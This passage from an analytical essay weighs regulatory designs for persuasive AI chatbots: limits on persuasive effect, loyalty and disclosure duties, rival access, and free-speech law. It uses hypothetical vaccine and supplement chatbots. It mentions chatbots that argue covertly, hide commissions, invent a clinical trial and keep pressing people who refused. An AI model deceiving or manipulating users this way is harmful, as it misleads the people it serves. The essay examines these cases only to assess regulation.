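If all persuasion mixes reasons with other influences, a regulator could stop trying to separate them and limit their combined effect. The early OpenAI scale came close to this approach. Researchers already measure such effects, but Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in the UK, the US and India, and warn that results from one region may not hold in another. A limit based on UK participants might therefore be too strict or too lax for people in India.

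This design can't separate the two chatbots. If each moves parents by ten points on a 100-point scale, a limit of eight points stops both. The limit also penalises good explanations, since giving people facts and evidence was the most effective strategy in the British experiments on political persuasion. The clinic could comply by making its chatbot worse at explaining the vaccine.

A regulator could instead limit how persuasive a system may be when it has nothing good to recommend, as with the capsules. That would make much more sense than limiting all persuasion, but it amounts to asking whether the chatbot's influence depends on how good its reasons are. The regulator would also need to know which product works.

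A limit on an AI system's persuasive effect is easier to defend if exceeding it leads to further checks rather than an immediate ban. A company whose chatbot proved unusually persuasive might have to let outsiders test the chatbot's accuracy and inspect its instructions. It may also make sense to count how many people a system reaches, since even a small effect on each person can matter if there are enough of them.

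### Loyalty and disclosure

The law professor Jack Balkin has argued since the 2010s that companies holding people's personal data should owe those people duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers. He calls such companies "information fiduciaries". A version for persuasive AI would require a system to serve the user, or at least to tell the user whose interests it serves. EU insurance law already requires sellers to act in their customers' best interests.

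An inspector can examine a chatbot's instructions, the results its developers rewarded in training, and who pays when it succeeds. That is easier than finding out whether a human salesman cares about his customers. The rule would also apply to the chatbot that argued covertly about basic income, however small its effect.

Under a rule that required only disclosure, the supplement chatbot could say that it earns the company $40 a month for each customer and then continue exactly as before. In the conspiracy-theory experiment, belief fell by nearly as much when people knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds as when they didn't. So a disclosure rule would protect the father's right to know, but it might not change his decision.

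A duty of loyalty is more demanding, because a loyal adviser that knew the capsules were useless couldn't recommend them at all. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in 2019, arguing that companies already owe duties to their shareholders that may conflict with loyalty to users. That conflict is obvious for the supplement company, whose profits depend on selling capsules that nobody needs.

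The clinic has a different conflict, because its chatbot may owe loyalty to the father, who asked the question, or to the daughter, who is the patient. Vaccinating her also protects her classmates, whom the clinic may care about even if the father doesn't. The practitioner who opposes vaccines could build a chatbot that sincerely tried to serve the same family and advised them to refuse the vaccine. Somebody would still have to decide which chatbot was right about the family's interests.

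### Access for rival persuaders

The political critic worries less about any one message than about who has the power to classify messages. She could therefore try to limit that power by capping any one persuader's share of an audience or requiring it to give opponents access. The EU code for general-purpose models moves toward this approach by listing concentration of power among the risks to consider and a model's number of users among the sources of risk.

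From 1949 to 1987, the fairness doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and present contrasting views on them. A similar rule for AI might require a company with most of the market to let the father open a conversation with a chatbot whose instructions came from someone else.

An opposing chatbot could point out that a trial the first chatbot mentioned never took place. But if both made as many claims as the chatbots that debated British policy, the father would have to weigh about 74 claims instead of 37. The practitioner who opposes vaccines would presumably demand access too. Granting it might make the evidence look evenly balanced when it isn't, but refusing it would require someone to decide which opponents deserve to be heard.

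The supplement has the opposite problem, because hardly anyone makes money by arguing against a useless capsule. A consumer group might do it, but without public funding the company could easily face no opposition.

This design also suits some skeptics better than others. If speech is only a force, adding an opposing force may keep one speaker from dominating, but it gives no reason to expect the father to decide better. Skeptics can expect that only if they think listeners can use an exchange of arguments to find mistakes.

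### Whether the line comes back

Each of these designs still requires someone to make a decision that resembles drawing the line between persuasion and manipulation. A court has to decide which changes of mind count as harms, and a regulator has to decide what loyalty to a user requires. Even OpenAI's critical threshold applied only to beliefs that went against people's natural interest. Few people would say a company harmed a smoker by persuading him to quit. But if it persuades a religious man to give up his faith, he may be grateful while his family thinks he has lost what mattered most to him.

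Still, most of the distinctions that return are narrower than the one between persuasion and manipulation. People with opposite loyalties can check whether a chatbot invented a trial, hid a commission or charged a customer without permission. A skeptic who thinks manipulation is too vague a concept can accept all these tests without contradicting herself. Someone who thinks persuasion makes claims true has more trouble, because she can't say that the trial was invented regardless of what people come to believe about it.

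The most useful distinction between the two chatbots is that the vaccine works and the capsules don't. A law that required sellers to prove that a health product works before selling it would stop the supplement chatbot and leave the vaccination chatbot alone, without any theory of persuasion. American law requires such proof for medicines but not for supplements. This approach works for products because people can test them, but it doesn't help with political opinions, which nobody has to prove effective before promoting.

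Suppose the vaccination chatbot tells the truth, discloses its instructions and gives good advice, but chooses each sentence for its effect on a frightened parent. None of the substitute rules clearly covers this case, unless one of them brings back a standard for good reasoning. A skeptic may accept leaving such cases to individual conscience. A defender of the line will think the law leaves something out, though she may agree that officials shouldn't try to police it.

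### The worry about free speech

Critics fear that without a principled line, officials could use a ban on manipulation against any speech that is too effective. The American disputes over "misinformation" give these critics some reason to worry.

American courts treat the two chatbots differently from a political campaigner. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the government may ban misleading commercial advertising, so false claims about the capsules have no constitutional protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals because the First Amendment can protect even deliberate lies. A ban on manipulative political speech would be much harder to defend than a ban on fake cures or a law against fraud.

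It may matter that the speaker is a machine. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling early in a case about a teenager's suicide, declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. But the worry remains, because people also have an interest in hearing arguments, whoever or whatever produced them. A father who wants to hear a machine's best case against a vaccine loses something if the state forbids the machine to make it.

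The free speech worry applies very unevenly to the substitute designs. A limit on persuasive effect is the hardest to defend, because it restricts speakers for winning their listeners' agreement. The Supreme Court has also struck down one form of forced access for opponents, a law that gave political candidates a right to reply in newspapers that had criticised them (*Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, 1974). Requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, or who pays for it, interferes much less with speech, because every speaker can comply without changing their opinion.

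Defenders of the AI Act can add that its conditions about harm and impaired choice protect speech by preventing officials from banning an argument merely because they consider it manipulative. The Commission also says the ban should be interpreted narrowly, partly because the fines are high. As a result, the ban misses some real manipulation, such as lying to the father for his daughter's good.

### The worry that skepticism disarms regulators

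A company accused of manipulation could quote the skeptics in its defence. Its lawyers might say that every doctor uses tone and framing, that philosophers can't agree on a definition, and that the regulator is only objecting to the product. If judges accepted these arguments, laws that depend on the word "manipulative" would be hard to enforce, and the companies with the most persuasive systems would benefit most.

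The argument doesn't fully support the company's position. Courts already decide cases of undue influence without an exact boundary, and the fact that framing is everywhere doesn't excuse inventing a clinical trial. But the lawyers are right that a company shouldn't face a fine of 7% of its turnover if it had no way of knowing that its conduct was illegal. That is a reason to reserve the heaviest penalties for clearly defined acts and to use vaguer standards for inspections, warnings or orders to change a product.

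Skepticism could also give regulators too much power. An official who believed that all persuasion was manipulation might conclude that she could restrict any of it. That should worry the skeptics who began by distrusting officials. But denying that there is a principled line doesn't give the company a right to sell its capsules by any means, or the regulator a right to stop it.

For the capsules, a regulator could first ask the company for evidence supporting the claims about what they do. She could then check what the chatbot told customers about the company's interest in the sale, and whether it kept pressing people who had refused. She would have to decide whether the chatbot's warmth was manipulative only if the company passed all these checks, and by then the question might not be worth her time.
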